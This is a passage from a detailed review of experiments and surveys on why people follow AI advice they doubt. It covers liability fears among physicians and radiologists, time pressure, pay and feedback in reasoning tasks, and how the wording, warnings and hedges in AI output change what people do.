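US adults rated a decision 0.42 points lower when it went against the AI's advice, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard, and both differences were statistically significant. German physicians rated a nonstandard dose 0.76 points lower when it went against the advice, but the 0.24-point difference for the standard dose was not significant. Among German adults, the rating dropped by a significant 0.30 points for the standard dose and barely changed for the nonstandard one. Contradicting the AI therefore carried some penalty, but it was modest and depended on who was judging.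 Every average was above the middle of the scale, so people on average considered even the lowest-rated decision more reasonable than not.

A physician who rejects standard advice departs from both the AI and normal practice, and all three groups rated that lower than accepting it. When the AI recommended a nonstandard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice received similar ratings, presumably because accepting it followed the AI and rejecting it followed normal practice. Pressure to comply is therefore strongest when the AI recommends standard practice. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that a physician concerned about liability should overrule such advice only with a firm belief that another treatment is much better. A physician who only suspects this would be legally safer following the advice.

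### Radiologists and the permanent record

The mock-juror experiments measure how people assign blame, not what radiologists do when they expect to be blamed. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing behaviour. Six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. They worked without AI the first time, and in the later sessions they saw results they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong. Eight flagged patients who did not have cancer, and four missed patients who did.

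Before one session, the researchers told the radiologists that the AI's results would stay in the patient's file. Before another, they said the results would not be saved. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis, partly because this person had not fully believed the cover story.

| | No AI | Wrong AI result, deleted | Wrong AI result, kept on file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unneeded follow-up for patients without cancer | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% |
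| Missed follow-up for patients with cancer | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

The difference between keeping and deleting the AI's result was statistically significant for unneeded follow-up but not for missed cancers. Keeping a result on file doesn't affect whether it is right, so any effect of the record is hard to explain by radiologists believing the AI more. It looks more like radiologists complying to be safe. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing seems safer when a disagreement will be on record.

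Keeping the AI results on file had only a small effect, though. Wrong flags raised unneeded follow-up by about 35 percentage points when the results stayed on file and by about 29 points when they didn't. The 5.5-point difference corresponds to about two of the 40 readings that five radiologists made of eight images. With so few radiologists and images, the true effect could easily be close to zero. It could also be larger in a hospital, since the radiologists in the experiment knew that no patient could sue them.

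Outside the laboratory, some institutions permanently keep AI findings on the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, which also cites a survey in which over 52% of breast-imaging specialists named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress. In another survey, *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, only two of 65 radiologists agreed that they trusted an AI tool for detecting brain bleeds when it conflicted with their first impression. About half trusted it when it agreed with them. If radiologists with these views follow a conflicting result, trust is unlikely to be the reason, but the survey measured their attitudes, not what they did.

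Grayson Baird, who worked on both the juror experiments and the X-ray study, argues that radiologists have too much to lose by disagreeing with AI. According to Penn State, he adds that patients suffer the anxiety and discomfort of the resulting unnecessary tests. The X-ray results fit his argument about radiologists but are too slight to establish it.

### Treating the AI as responsible

People can also be more willing to follow an answer they doubt if they think part of the blame for a mistake will fall on the AI. People who share a task tend to feel less responsible for it and put in less effort, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In the flight simulations, for example, adding a second crew member did not reduce automation bias, perhaps because each left some of the checking to the other.

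In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied whether people share responsibility with an AI in this way. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's, and about half also saw a feature-based explanation. The researchers set the AI to be wrong half the time and gave participants no feedback. On average, each participant switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one about once.

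In a survey after the task, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it was, and how far the outcome was its responsibility. Those who found its reasoning clearer also gave it more responsibility, and those who gave it more responsibility had given up more correct answers. Matschak and colleagues estimated these links with the kind of mediation analysis described in the last section, here with two mediators:

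$0.173 = -0.255 + 0.217 + 0.211$

Overall, people who found the AI clearer gave up more correct answers (total effect 0.173), although they gave up fewer when responsibility and trust were held equal (direct effect $-0.255$). The total is positive because the indirect effects through responsibility (0.217) and trust in the AI's competence (0.211) together outweigh the direct effect.

Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can encourage people to rely on wrong advice, but their evidence is weaker than it appears from the equation. They randomised only whether people saw an explanation. Seeing one had a correlation of 0.10 with giving the AI responsibility and 0.105 with giving up correct answers. Neither is statistically significant, because the threshold in a sample of 200 is about 0.14. The stronger links are between factors that were not randomised, so they do not show cause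 and effect.

Another problem is that participants rated responsibility after the last car, and one survey item described the outcome as "the responsibility (contribution) of the AI". Someone who had adopted many of the AI's answers could truthfully say that it had contributed a lot. Following the AI may therefore have produced the ratings, rather than the other way round.

Even if people feel less responsible when they follow an AI, they may still be legally liable. Courts do not treat an AI as something that can bear legal responsibility, and half of the mock jurors in the first brain-bleed experiment sided against a radiologist who had made the same mistake as the AI. Radiologists are divided about who should be responsible for such errors. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another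 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### Who has to give reasons

An employer can discourage staff from overriding an AI even when there is no threat of a lawsuit. Suppose an insurer lets its staff accept an AI's recommendation with one click but requires a written reason and a supervisor's approval to reject it. Rejecting a recommendation takes ten minutes and draws attention, so staff have a reason to accept recommendations they doubt, especially when the likely error is small.

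The rule would also make the insurer's figures hard to interpret. If staff rejected only 2% of recommendations, the AI might be very accurate, or staff might be avoiding the paperwork. Reviewing a random sample of accepted recommendations would help distinguish these explanations, because reviewers would find errors that staff had let through. Asking staff privately which recommendations they had doubted would show how many of those errors they had suspected.

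Matschak and colleagues propose requiring users to justify accepting an AI's explanation when it leads them to change their first judgment, rather than requiring them to justify keeping that judgment. This would discourage some good changes of mind, which matters more when the AI is usually right than it did in their experiment. Asking for reasons in both cases would remove the imbalance, but might not make anyone more careful. Recruiters in the responsibility group expected questions about their reasoning whatever they chose, but did not check significantly more than people who expected none.

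## Time pressure, the cost of checking, and rewards for accuracy

A person who doubts an AI's answer can often check it by redoing the sum, reading the source or running the code. But checking takes time, while accepting the answer may take one click. The person can therefore leave the doubt unresolved even when disagreeing would bring no blame or discomfort.

### When a check is worth the time

The earlier comparison of overriding and complying left out the option of checking first. Suppose a person thinks the AI's answer has a probability $q$ of being wrong. A check takes time $k$ and finds a share $s$ of errors, and each error found saves a loss $L$, measured in the same units as the time. Checking pays on average when

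$q s L > k, \quad \text{that is, when } q > \dfrac{k}{sL}$

Suppose that a mistake in a program would take an hour to repair later and that checking finds 90% of mistakes. A five-minute check is worthwhile if the chance of a mistake is above about 9% ($5/54$), but a 20-minute check is worthwhile only above about 37% ($20/54$). A programmer who puts the chance at 20% should do the short check but skip the long one. If only the long check were available, it would be sensible for the programmer to use the code unchecked, despite believing it has a one-in-five chance of being wrong.

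A deadline raises $k$, because time spent checking one doubt leaves less for other work. Paying people for correct answers raises $L$. If a colleague has to fix the mistake, $L$ may be small for the programmer but large for the company. Feedback mainly changes $q$, since people who have seen an AI fail have reason to expect more errors.

### An assistant that was secretly right or wrong

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested time limits, pay and feedback in three experiments. In total, 1,372 people took part, including those in a small online repeat of the first experiment. Each participant answered seven reasoning problems, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five.

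Participants with access to the assistant, a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, could consult or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short justification. Participants then typed their own answer. The table shows how often they gave the assistant's answer after consulting it.

| Experiment and condition | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers |
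|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per problem | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Study 1 had 359 participants, 121 of whom worked without the assistant. The others consulted it on just over half of the problems. They overrode it more often when it was wrong than when it was right, so they could partly tell the difference, but they still followed about four in five of its wrong answers.

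That figure overstates the damage, because many participants would have made the same mistake alone. People without the assistant answered 45.8% of problems correctly. Those with access to it got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Wrong answers therefore lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. Participants consulted the assistant on 52.8% of these problems. If having access made no difference when they didn't consult it, every 100 consultations led to about 27 fewer correct answers ($14.3 / 0.528$).

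### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave interpret these results as cognitive surrender, a tendency to hand judgment, effort and responsibility to an AI. They treat AI as a third system of thinking, "System 3", alongside fast and slow thinking. They contrast surrender with cognitive offloading, in which people delegate part of a task but keep thinking about it, as with a calculator. They don't consider surrender irrational in itself, because an AI may be more accurate than the person.

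The confidence ratings give some support to the idea that participants had few doubts. In Study 1, average confidence was 77.0 out of 100 with the assistant and 65.3 without it, although about half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In Study 3, participants rated their confidence after every problem, and the average was 82.2 with access to the assistant and 77.5 without it. Their confidence did not differ significantly depending on whether the assistant was right or wrong.

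But Shaw and Nave inferred surrender from participants' answers, and people can give the same wrong answer for different reasons. One participant might copy "ten cents" without thinking. Another might reach ten cents independently and take the assistant's answer as confirmation. A third might suspect a trick, fail to find it and give the assistant's answer anyway. Shaw and Nave would count all three as surrendering, though only the third followed an answer despite doubting it.

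The experiments cannot separate these cases because participants never rated how likely the assistant's answer was to be wrong. In Study 3, participants rated their own final answers, and the average rating includes problems on which they overrode the assistant or never consulted it.

Some people were much more likely than others to follow wrong answers. Shaw and Nave combined the three experiments to estimate the odds of following a wrong answer rather than rejecting it and solving the problem correctly. These odds were multiplied by 4.36 for each one-standard-deviation increase in trust in AI, by 0.46 for the same increase in enjoyment of effortful thinking, and by 0.37 for the same increase in scores on a short intelligence test. Checking may feel like less effort to people who enjoy thinking and take less time for people who are good at it. People who are good at reasoning may also notice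 more errors, so these differences don't show who was more willing to act on a doubt.

### Thirty seconds per problem

In Study 2, 228 of the 485 participants had 30 seconds for each problem and the others had no limit. The limit made people less accurate. On a problem that each participant had to solve without the assistant, 46.9% of those with no limit answered correctly, compared with 32.6% of those with 30 seconds. On problems where the assistant was available, accuracy was 51.9% without the limit and 38.9% with it.

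The time limit did not reliably make people follow more wrong answers. They followed 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. They also followed fewer correct answers under the limit, but Shaw and Nave found no statistically significant change in how well people told correct advice from wrong.

Some participants may have run out of time, since they had only 30 seconds to read the problem, question the assistant and type an answer. Shaw and Nave scored missing answers as incorrect. If they also counted missing answers as not following the assistant, the time limit would have lowered both follow rates even if no one rejected its advice.

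Following the AI's answer also took longer in this experiment than it does with many workplace systems, because participants had to open a chat and ask for help. They did so slightly less often with the time limit (49.9% of problems) than without it (53.9%). Time pressure might have a larger effect when a system displays its recommendation automatically, because following it would be much quicker than working out an answer.

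Using the assistant seems to have been a reasonable strategy for people in a hurry, even though it was right only about half the time. Under the time limit, participants who consulted it on at least two problems got 71.3% right when its answer was correct and 12.1% when it was wrong, or about 42% on average. Those who consulted it once or never got 34.0% right. Without the limit, the two groups did about equally well, at roughly 50% and 51.5%. Participants chose how often to consult the assistant, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

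### Where the 12-point figure comes from

Some press accounts say that time pressure made people 12 percentage points less likely to override wrong answers. That figure comes from the combined analysis, not from the follow rates in Study 2. Shaw and Nave examined every case in which someone consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer. They separated correct overrides from failed ones, in which the person rejected the assistant's answer but still got the problem wrong. The approximate figures in the table are calculated from the changes they report.

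| Condition | Followed the wrong answer | Overrode it correctly | Overrode it but was still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit, pay or feedback | about 76% | about 18% | about 6% |
| 30 seconds per problem | about 80% | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Pay and feedback | 57.9% | 37.1% | about 5% |

The time limit reduced correct overrides by about 12 points but raised failed overrides by about 8, so total overrides fell by only about 4 points, from 24% to 20%. Many participants with 30 seconds still gave an answer other than the assistant's, but they seldom found the correct one. This suggests that time pressure mainly made it harder for people to correct an answer they doubted, and did less to reduce their willingness to reject it.

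Shaw and Nave also report that time pressure increased surrender, with an odds ratio of 3.19. The odds ratio compares following the AI with correctly overriding it, so it too reflects the fall in correct answers. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88.

The two analyses still differ on how often people with the time limit followed wrong answers, with a rate of 72.3% in one and about 80% in the other. Only Study 2 had a time limit, so both rates should describe the same cases. Shaw and Nave do not explain the difference. The combined analysis may have left out cases in which people ran out of time. If about 10% of the cases had no answer, excluding them would raise 72.3% to about 80%.

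### Pay and immediate feedback

Study 3 tested whether people would check more carefully if accuracy mattered to them. Of its 450 participants, 238 earned $0.20 for each correct answer, along with an entry in a $20 lottery, and learned immediately after each problem whether they had been right. The others received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

Pay and feedback together raised the share of wrong answers that people overrode from 20.0% to 42.3% and lowered the share of correct answers they overrode from 12.4% to 7.8%. Participants became better at telling when the assistant was wrong, presumably because they worked through more of the problems. Greater suspicion alone would have raised both rates, as the warning in the earlier example did. On the problem without the assistant, 64.2% of the people who received pay and feedback answered correctly, compared with 42.4% of the others.

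Shaw and Nave did not test pay and feedback separately, so either could account for most of the improvement. Pay gives people a reason to spend time on a doubt. Feedback shows them that the assistant makes mistakes, as it did on about half of the problems in this experiment. In the study by Jones and colleagues, people who got feedback gave in less than half as often, which suggests that feedback can have a large effect. Separating the two effects in Shaw and Nave's task would require one group that received only pay and another that received only feedback.

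The distinction matters because employers can reward accuracy more easily than they can provide immediate feedback. A doctor may not learn for months whether a diagnosis was right, and a recruiter may never find out how a rejected applicant would have performed. Paying for accuracy would also help less when people have no way to check an answer. People solving the bat-and-ball problem can check whether the two prices add up to $1.10, but a bonus would not have let the drone pilots look again at a photograph that had disappeared from the screen.

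Even with pay and feedback, participants followed 57.7% of the wrong answers, though 20 cents is a small sum. A flat fee gives people little reason to spend time checking, so experiments that pay a flat fee may overstate how often people follow wrong advice when accuracy matters to them. For example, the film quiz experiments that found a fall in accuracy did not reward correct answers.

### Pathologists with ten seconds

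Specialists may respond to time pressure differently because they can judge the evidence quickly. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) tested 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate displayed. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

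The companion paper *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) reports that the image blurred after three quarters of the countdown, although participants could still enter an estimate after the countdown ended. The timer therefore also limited how long they could see the image clearly.

To measure how far participants moved towards the AI, Rosbach and colleagues calculated

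$r = \dfrac{|F - I|}{|F - A| + |F - I|}$

where $I$ is the person's first estimate, $A$ the AI's estimate and $F$ the final one. If a pathologist first said 20%, the AI said 40% and the pathologist then said 30%, $r$ would be 0.5. The average was 0.49 without the countdown and 0.55 with it, a small but statistically significant increase.

The countdown did not increase how often wrong advice replaced a correct judgment. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a certain genetic test. Participants switched from a correct estimate to a wrong one that agreed with the AI in 19 of 280 cases (about 7%) without the countdown and the same number with it. Both totals include cases in which the AI was right or the participant started out wrong, so 7% understates how often participants gave up a correct judgment when the AI contradicted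 it.

The 7% may also include changes that the AI did not cause. People often give different estimates when they judge the same image twice, and no group repeated the task without the AI. This is also weak evidence about doubt, because after two weeks participants may not have remembered their first estimate and so may not have known they were contradicting it.

In the 38 cases of harmful switching, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made these errors more severe, though not more frequent. But each condition had only 19 cases and the errors varied widely, so the 8.4-point difference has a standard error of roughly 6 points and could easily be due to chance.

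Giving the AI more weight under time pressure may also have been sensible, because people should rely more on an adviser when their own judgment becomes less accurate and the adviser's does not. When participants worked alone, their average error rose from 13.6 percentage points without the countdown to 15.3 with it. When they had the AI, their average error was 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

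The companion paper uses the same experiment to study confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that agrees with what they already believe. Rosbach and colleagues expected time pressure to strengthen this bias but concluded that it weakened it. When the person and the AI had erred in the same direction, each percentage point of initial distance between their estimates corresponded to 0.65 points of final distance without the countdown and 0.56 with it. However, if people give the AI's estimate a fixed weight $w$, their final distance from it is $(1-w)$ times their initial distance, so the fall from 0.65 to 0.56 could mean that people under time pressure gave all AI advice more weight, whether or not it agreed with them.

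Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, reanalysed the same data and found that more experienced participants relied less on the AI. Their review of earlier research leaves the effect of time pressure unsettled, since reliance on automation rose under time pressure in one experiment and fell in another. They also note that pathologists usually face a pile of samples rather than a countdown for each one. A pathologist with a pile can spend an extra minute on a sample that seems wrong and make up the time elsewhere, which a countdown prevents.

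### Using AI more is not following more errors

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* shows why researchers need to compare decisions before and after advice. Participants made an initial decision about faces, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system and then decided again. When the system was wrong, their final accuracy fell as time pressure increased. But their initial accuracy fell too, and the researchers found no significant change in how many of the system's errors people accepted. Each participant saw only two errors at each of the three levels of time pressure, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

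*Offloading Score* (2026), by contrast, cites "robust evidence" that time pressure increases reliance, and uses this to test a new measure of how much people depend on AI. The researchers asked 40 people to build web applications with any AI tools they liked, and gave half of them one hour and the other half four. They reasoned that if the measure works, the one-hour group should score higher. Time pressure plausibly increases how much of the work people hand to AI, but someone can let an AI write more of a program without accepting more code that they suspect is wrong.

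### Software developers who distrust AI and use it

Outside the laboratory, most software developers use AI, and many say they distrust it. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of their output. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 66% encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said that debugging AI code took longer. Nearly correct code takes effort to check because the mistake isn't obvious.

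Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026) reports that 49% of developers who used AI daily trusted it in the 2025 survey, compared with 30% of weekly users. The developers who used AI most were therefore not necessarily the ones who distrusted it. People may use AI more because they trust it, or come to trust it through use.

Developers' trust in AI output often depends on how easily they can check it, according to Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026*. Of the 14,304 people who answered the question, 48.0% said they trusted AI output when they could easily verify it. Another 16.3% trusted it only for low-risk tasks, and the same share trusted it for many tasks but not for important decisions. Only 6.6% trusted it for important decisions as well, and 12.3% did not trust it for most tasks.

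Stack Overflow describes this as a rise in trust from 31% to more than 87% in one year, but the answer options changed, and the 87% includes everyone who chose any form of conditional trust. A developer who trusts only code that is easy to verify could have counted as distrustful in 2025 and trusting in 2026 without changing their mind. The respondents are also not a random sample. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that they chose to take part and Stack Overflow recruits them mainly through its own website, blog and email list.

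Other surveys suggest that developers cannot check everything AI produces. Sonar, which sells code-checking tools, received over 1,100 responses to its 2026 survey, according to *Results from the 2026 State of Code Developer Survey are here!* Of these respondents, 96% did not fully trust AI code, but only 48% always checked it. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey 2027* reports that AI writes 65% of the code developers add to their projects and that 76% of developers can't verify it fast enough.

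*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, run by LeadDev, a publisher for software teams. Of those surveyed, 45% named the capacity to review code as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review and, like Sonar, benefits if companies believe that checking is a problem.

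Some companies save time on checking by giving the job to AI. In the LeadDev survey, 47% said their organisations relied on AI coding agents to review code that those agents had written. But an agent may miss its own mistakes for the same reason that it made them. A developer who doubts the code may then wrongly dismiss that doubt because the agent approved the code.

### General distrust and particular doubts

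In Sonar's figures, 96% don't fully trust AI code and 52% don't always check it, so at least 48% must do both if the same people answered both questions. This may not show that many people follow AI answers they doubt, because distrusting AI code in general is different from doubting a particular piece of it.

Suppose a developer believes that 95% of an AI's code changes are correct. The developer doesn't fully trust the AI and expects about five mistakes in every 100 changes, but still thinks that any one change with no sign of a problem is very probably right. Accepting that change unchecked carries a small known risk, which may be reasonable if checking would take a long time and a mistake would be easy to fix.

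A developer who doesn't always check may still check every change that seems wrong. That developer would act on every doubt but fall outside Sonar's 48% who always check. Another developer might check every change, find something suspicious and accept it anyway because a deadline is close. That developer would count among the 48% despite following an answer they doubted.

General distrust can still affect particular decisions by making people look for errors, but it does not help them identify which answers are wrong. A survey could measure doubted compliance more directly by asking developers about the last AI-written change they suspected had a mistake, whether they checked it, and what they did if they had no time to check. Comparing their answers with the project's later bug reports would show how often their suspicions were right.

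## How the wording of the output changes what people do

The wording of an AI's answer can make people doubt that answer, or make it easier for them to act on a doubt they already have. Designers choose whether a system tells people what to do or only describes what it has found, whether to publish its accuracy or its error rate, and whether its answers express confidence. Any of these choices can also lead people to reject correct advice more often.

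### Instructions and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, compared AI output worded as instructions with output worded as descriptions. In the study, 438 clinicians and 516 lay people each read eight summaries of calls to an invented crisis hotline. Every call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and participants had to choose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers told them to call the police only if they thought the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

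One group decided without AI. The others saw advice from a language model, either an unbiased one or one that the researchers had trained to suggest the police much more often for African-American and Muslim men. Some of them received an instruction, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw the message "our model has flagged this call for risk of violence", or no flag if the model favoured medical help. Participants knew that a risk of violence was the only reason to call the police, so a flag carried the same information as an instruction.

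People who decided without AI showed no detectable bias. Clinicians who received biased instructions from the AI had 1.54 times the odds of calling the police for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times the odds for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For lay people, the ratios were 1.55 and 1.72. If people called the police for 30% of white men, a ratio of 1.54 would mean about 40% for African-American men in the same situation. When the AI gave biased flags instead of instructions, none of these ratios differed significantly from 1.

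This doesn't quite prove that flags removed the bias, because two effects can be similar in size even when only one is statistically significant. Judging by the published confidence intervals, flags clearly reduced the religious bias, but the reduction in racial bias could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that people followed flags less closely than instructions. The table shows the factor by which advice to call the police multiplied the odds that participants did so.

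| | Instruction, unbiased model | Instruction, biased model | Flag, unbiased model | Flag, biased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 2.74 | 2.82 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Lay people | 2.87 | 3.82 | 1.18 | 0.99 |

Flags also weakened the influence of the unbiased model. Lay people hardly responded to flags from either model, so they avoided the bias by largely ignoring the AI. Clinicians still followed the unbiased flags to some extent. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have thought following the biased flags would mean calling the police unreasonably often. The calls participants judged had no correct answers, so the experiment cannot show how much good advice people missed by ignoring flags.

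Participants did not know that the model might be biased, and a flag gave them no new reason to suspect it. In *Subtle biases in AI can influence emergency decisions*, Nadis (2022) reports an explanation from Hammaad Adam, who led the study: an instruction leaves little room for doubt, whereas a flag "leaves room for a participant's own interpretation". On this account, flags make it easier for people to act on their own view. Sending an ambulance after an instruction to call the police contradicts the AI, but after a flag, a person can accept that there is some risk and still send an ambulance because they judge the risk too small to matter. A flag may therefore lower $D$, the discomfort of disagreeing in the earlier formula. However, the researchers did not ask about doubt, and people may just have paid less attention to flags.

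### Evidence without a recommendation

The closest later experiments removed the recommendation instead of rewording it, so they are not direct replications. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some received a yes-or-no recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Others could explore evidence and uncertainty but received no recommendation, and a control group worked without AI.

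To find out how much evidence people wanted before saying yes, Benk and Miller calculated

$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$

where $H$ is the share of real themes a person detected, $F$ is the share of absent themes they wrongly reported, and $z$ converts each share to a position on a bell curve. A lower $c$ means that the person says yes on weaker evidence. Recommendations lowered $c$ by between 0.19 and 0.34 compared with the control group, depending on what accompanied them. Evidence alone lowered it by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Overall accuracy was about the same in every group.

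Benk and Miller describe the shift as a hidden bias and found that people with more knowledge of the task were just as susceptible to it. But the gap between a bare recommendation and evidence alone was only 0.10, and each estimate had a standard error of 0.06, so the two formats may not differ. People without AI were very reluctant to say yes, with $c$ at about 1.16 where 0 would be neutral, so lowering $c$ was not necessarily harmful.

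Leaving out recommendations can make AI support less helpful. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested AI support for medical emergencies on people trained to make such decisions. Their decisions improved when the AI gave them both a summary and a recommendation, but the summary alone did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy. The researchers suggest that a conflicting recommendation pushes people to consider another decision, while a summary may not. A recommendation can therefore lead people to question their own answer, which is most useful when the AI is more accurate than they are.

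### Accuracy and error rates

People may respond differently to being told that an AI is right 80% of the time than to being told that it is wrong 20% of the time, though the two figures are equivalent. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested this with a simulated medical task. Participants classified images of tissue as diseased or healthy according to whether most cells were dark or light. An AI's label appeared above each of the first 60 images. The label was wrong on ten of them, all with the same narrow majority of 60% to 40%. Participants then classified 25 images without the AI.

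In the first experiment, the researchers told some of the 175 students that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, told others that 80% were correct, and gave the rest no figure. The second experiment, with 198 people recruited online, replaced the figures with a general warning that AI systems "can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations". The third experiment repeated the second with 243 people and added a group that read the warning but never received AI labels.

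The table shows how often participants misclassified images. The last column covers images with the opposite 60-to-40 majority, which the AI labelled correctly.

| Experiment and information | AI wrong | Same type of image, AI switched off | AI right, opposite majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% | 5% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | about 14% | 6% |
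| 2: no warning | about 30% | about 28% | 6% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% | 5% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% | 3% |
| 3: warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% | 13% |

Stating an AI's error rate may reduce the following of wrong advice more than stating its accuracy rate, but the evidence is weak. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising errors worked better. The averages are in that order, but the seven-point gap between the two groups was not statistically significant (its standard error is about six points). Only the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Vicente and Matute also cite earlier experiments by Kim and Song, in which people accepted less advice when given either figure than when given none, with no difference between the two figures.

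A general warning had mixed results. In the second experiment, it cut errors on wrongly labelled images by about 12 percentage points. In the third, it cut them by three points, which was not statistically significant. The precision-weighted average reduction was about nine points, with a standard error of about four. Even with the warning, participants in the third experiment made far more errors on these images than people who had no AI.

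Neither the figures nor the warnings made people noticeably more likely to reject correct labels. But the images were easy to classify, so participants could see when a label was correct. In a task where people can't check the AI, a warning might lead them to reject more correct advice, since they couldn't tell which advice was wrong.

### Did the warnings create doubt?

Many participants seem to have noticed the AI's mistakes without a warning. In the first experiment, people who received no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22.3% of the time, close to the true rate of 16.7%. In the second, 81.6% of people who received no warning said they had noticed errors, compared with 93% of those who received one, so the warning may have helped some people notice them.

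People without a warning may not have followed wrong labels knowingly. Those who followed the AI most also tended to rate it as more accurate, so the people who noticed the errors may have been different from those who followed them.

Participants' behavior after the AI was switched off provides better evidence. Someone who had followed a wrong label against their own judgment should have classified the same type of image correctly once the label disappeared. In the third experiment, people who received no warning made 31 percentage points more errors than the unassisted group while the AI was on, and 18 points more after it was switched off. They therefore seem to have adopted much of the AI's mistaken rule. The other 13 points may include cases where people followed the AI despite doubting it, but also cases where they copied the label without looking at the image.

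For people who read the warning, the gap fell from 28 points to 9. The warning may have helped them keep their own view of the images, though it barely changed what they did while the AI was on. If so, it increased doubt more than it increased overrides. This is only a possibility, because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount after the AI was turned off.

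### Phrases such as "I'm not sure"

A warning at the start of a task covers every answer, while a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but..." covers only the answer it accompanies. According to *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), Kim and colleagues (2024) found that this phrase made people rely less on a language model when it was wrong, and that an impersonal phrase about uncertainty was less effective.

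Hedges can also encourage people to check. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, gave bilingual speakers hard geography questions and the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They relied less on hedged replies than on confident ones, but they relied most on plain replies that expressed no degree of certainty. A plain answer may therefore seem more certain than one that includes "definitely". Japanese speakers relied on hedged replies more in Japanese, where such phrases are common, than in English. Participants never saw a complete answer, so the experiment could not test whether hedges helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

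*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) did compare right and wrong answers. Its 210 participants saw recorded moves from a puzzle game. In each, a human had asked an AI to place a particular piece, and the AI had chosen one and sent a short message. Participants took the human's role and decided whether to accept the move. In the four conditions below, they could not see the board. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36% of the time.

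| Message participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| With a description, and hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| With a description, and hedges where the AI was uncertain | 50.2% | 60.1% |

People who saw the original messages had few doubts to act on, rating the chance that a move was right at 77.6 out of 100 on average. The description created doubt by letting participants compare the chosen piece with the one the human had asked for. It didn't make the AI sound less confident.

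Well-placed hedges increased doubt. When a wrong move was hedged, its average rating fell from 63 to 46 and acceptance fell from 59% to 34%. However, participants were judging recordings, so they could reject a move without fear of blame or other consequences.

The researchers could place those hedges so well only because they knew which moves were wrong. In the last condition, they instead placed hedges where the AI's own estimates suggested it was uncertain about the piece. These hedges fell on 29 wrong moves and 13 right ones. Because about 64% of all moves were wrong, a hedge was only about 1.25 times as likely on a wrong move as on a right one.

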